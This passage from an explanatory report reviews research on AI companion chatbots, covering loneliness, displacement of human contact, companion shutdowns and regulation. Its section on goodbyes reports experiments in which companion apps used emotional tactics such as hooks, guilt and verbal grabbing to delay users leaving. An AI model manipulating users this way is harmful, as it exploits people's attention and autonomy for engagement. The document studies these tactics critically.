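The path through human contact, however, has no such order, because the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside later chatbot use and well-being. Someone who became depressed in the tenth month might stop seeing friends, feel worse and talk to chatbots more, which would produce the same pattern even if chatbots had no effect. Early use had no detectable direct link with later well-being (−0.03, p = .51). Its only significant link was indirect, through heavy users'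 tendency to remain heavy users.

The path through human contact is also small. One standard deviation more chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people, and each additional standard deviation of that time went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplied together, these give 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being. The remaining direct link was −0.06, so human contact accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the total link between chatbot use and well-being. The direct link was no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't mean human contact explained most of the total.

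Researchers would need at least three surveys to measure chatbot use first, human contact next and well-being last, adjusting for earlier levels of each. The 12-month study of chatbots and loneliness described earlier used four surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Even four surveys can't rule out some other change in a person's life that affects chatbot use first and loneliness later. To rule that out, researchers have to decide at random who talks to an AI.

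### Assigning people to talk to an AI, or to stop

Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by around 9%, 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports.

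Sam improved students' mood more than journaling did and expressed more empathy than the human partners. If receiving care were what relieves loneliness, Sam should have reduced it the most. The researchers suggest that people also need to give care, since students were more likely to return it when their partner was a person. That would support the view that relationships matter and that an AI can't provide one.

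A much larger French trial found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial included 12,365 people and that the AI group also spent less time with friends and family.

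This is stronger evidence of displacement than the Character.AI surveys, but it doesn't show that warmth or attachment was responsible. The trial had no group assigned to daily conversations about impersonal topics, so the harm could have come from dwelling on problems, from the time the conversations took, or from daily reminders that participants were confiding in a machine.

AI use may displace time with other people even when the conversations aren't personal. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most used AI mainly for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day (a coefficient of −0.10, p = .03), saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had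 asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI. On this evidence, an AI that is more convenient than asking a colleague can make people a little lonelier, even if they have no bond with it and none of its replies are bad.

These trials can't rule out that AI companions help very isolated people. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the Canadian study, notes that students have many chances to meet people and that elderly people might benefit more. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but doesn't mention a comparison group.

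### What happens when a user says goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and extra purchases, so most of them gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what six popular apps do when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye, 200 times per app.

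In five of the apps, 37% of the companions' answers included an emotional tactic to delay the user's departure. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, never used such tactics, so companions can evidently work without them.

The researchers then had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes, choose a farewell message and receive one of six answers. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these answers, or a plainer neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

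| Answer to the goodbye | Messages the user then sent | Extra seconds | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

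Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they enjoyed it. The hook kept them writing by making them curious, and the more forceful appeals did so partly by making them angry. Many people replied just to be polite. In a sample of those who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

The most openly emotional appeal, "I need you", was the least effective of the five, and guilt did not explain any of the effects. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. These results favour the content view, since one well-chosen sentence was enough and ten more minutes of conversation made no difference. But 15 minutes is too short to build much of a relationship, and guilt might work much better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. De Freitas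 and colleagues say their experiments leave this possibility open.

The last column of the table matters for regulation. Clingy or coercive answers made people want to quit, so companies have a commercial reason to avoid them. The hook kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit, so competition between apps probably won't eliminate it.

### When a companion changes or disappears

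A company can also end a relationship that its customers want to continue. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, and users reported reactions resembling grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. Users still had the app and their companions, but the change in the content of the companions' responses was enough to make some users feel that they had lost someone.

Some users also became attached to OpenAI's GPT-4o, even though it was a general-purpose model. The company removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying customers within days after protests, and retired it again in February 2026. The protests show that some people cared a great deal, but not how many or for how long, because contented and indifferent users had no reason to speak up.

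Surveys of ordinary users give a milder picture. In the first survey of Zhang and colleagues' follow-up study, Character.AI users gave an average of 5.0 out of 7 to a statement that they would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available, but only 3.5 to one about feeling out of touch after some time without them. A year later, 108 of the 439 who answered again had stopped using the platform, and people who had mainly wanted companionship were about as likely to have stopped as anyone else.

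Leaving by choice is different from having a companion taken away, so these figures may understate the distress a shutdown would cause. The month-long steering trial, in which sadness rose mostly in the final week, suggests that the prospect of losing an AI is itself upsetting. No trial seems to have compared a sudden withdrawal with a gradual one. Until one does, giving users notice and letting them keep their conversations would be an easy precaution.

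### Rules on content, relationship and access

Lawmakers have mostly responded to the deaths and delusions alleged in lawsuits. The table sorts the main provisions by what they target.

| Law | Content | Relationship | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm; measures against sexually explicit material for minors | Notice that the companion is an AI if users could be misled; break reminders for known minors at least every three hours | Warning that companions may not suit some minors |
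| New York's AI companion law | Protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Notice at the start, and at least every three hours, that the companion is not human | |
| EU AI Act | | Notice that the user is dealing with an AI; ban on manipulation likely to cause significant harm | |
| UK Online Safety Act | Duties on illegal content and content harmful to children | | Age checks for pornography |

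New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. The EU's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025, and the AI Act set August 2026 as the start of its duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The UK designed its 2023 law mainly for search engines and services where users share content, so it fits a platform of user-made characters better than a private chatbot that one company writes and runs.

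Authorities have also acted without new laws. Italy's data protection regulator blocked Replika in February 2023, partly because the app did not check users' ages. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they monitor companions' effects on children and teenagers and how they make money from engagement. The orders do not restrict what the products can do.

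### Which rules the evidence supports

Self-harm protocols make sense under all three positions, because a reply that encourages suicide is dangerous whether or not the user has bonded with the chatbot. But a protocol that makes the chatbot answer every mention of sadness with a hotline number may drive away people who want to talk.

There is little evidence that telling people they are talking to an AI protects them. Most companion users already know, and in the 15-minute experiment people who knew got about as much relief as people who talked to a human. Revealing the product's aim might do more than labelling it an AI, as with the political chatbot that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested. A notice could say that a companion is designed to keep people talking, although nobody seems to have tested such a notice on companion users.

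Reminders every three hours will reach few people. In the follow-up study's first Character.AI survey, the average answer fell between the options for 10 to 30 minutes and 31 to 60 minutes of use a day. The reminders may still help the heaviest users, but they can't do much about a habit of half an hour every evening.

Limits on manipulative farewells have better support, since randomised experiments show that the tactics change behaviour without adding enjoyment. Someone who thinks the relationship drives the effects would object that these farewells exploit the bond, while someone who thinks the content does could ban particular kinds of sentence. Neither would need to wait until a user is attached, because the tactics work after five minutes. However, the measured loss is less than a minute and a half of someone's time, and no experiment has shown that these farewells make people lonelier.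 The EU's ban requires significant harm, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary manipulative farewell. As enacted, neither the California nor the New York law mentions farewells.

Age limits rest more on caution than on evidence, because nearly all the trials and surveys of companions involved adults. Teenagers use companions too. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used them for emotional or mental health support. Someone who thinks the content drives the effects might prefer to make the replies safe for teenagers instead of excluding them, but that would not be enough for someone who thinks the bond itself is the danger. If a bond helps isolated people, an age limit would also exclude lonely teenagers who might benefit.

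None of the four laws limits how much human contact an AI displaces, though displacement is the harm with the best experimental evidence. It would be hard to regulate, especially if ordinary assistants also cause it. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing companions that join conversations and activities with a user's partner, family or friends. The Canadian trial suggests a simpler product, a service that pairs lonely people and gets them to text each other every day.
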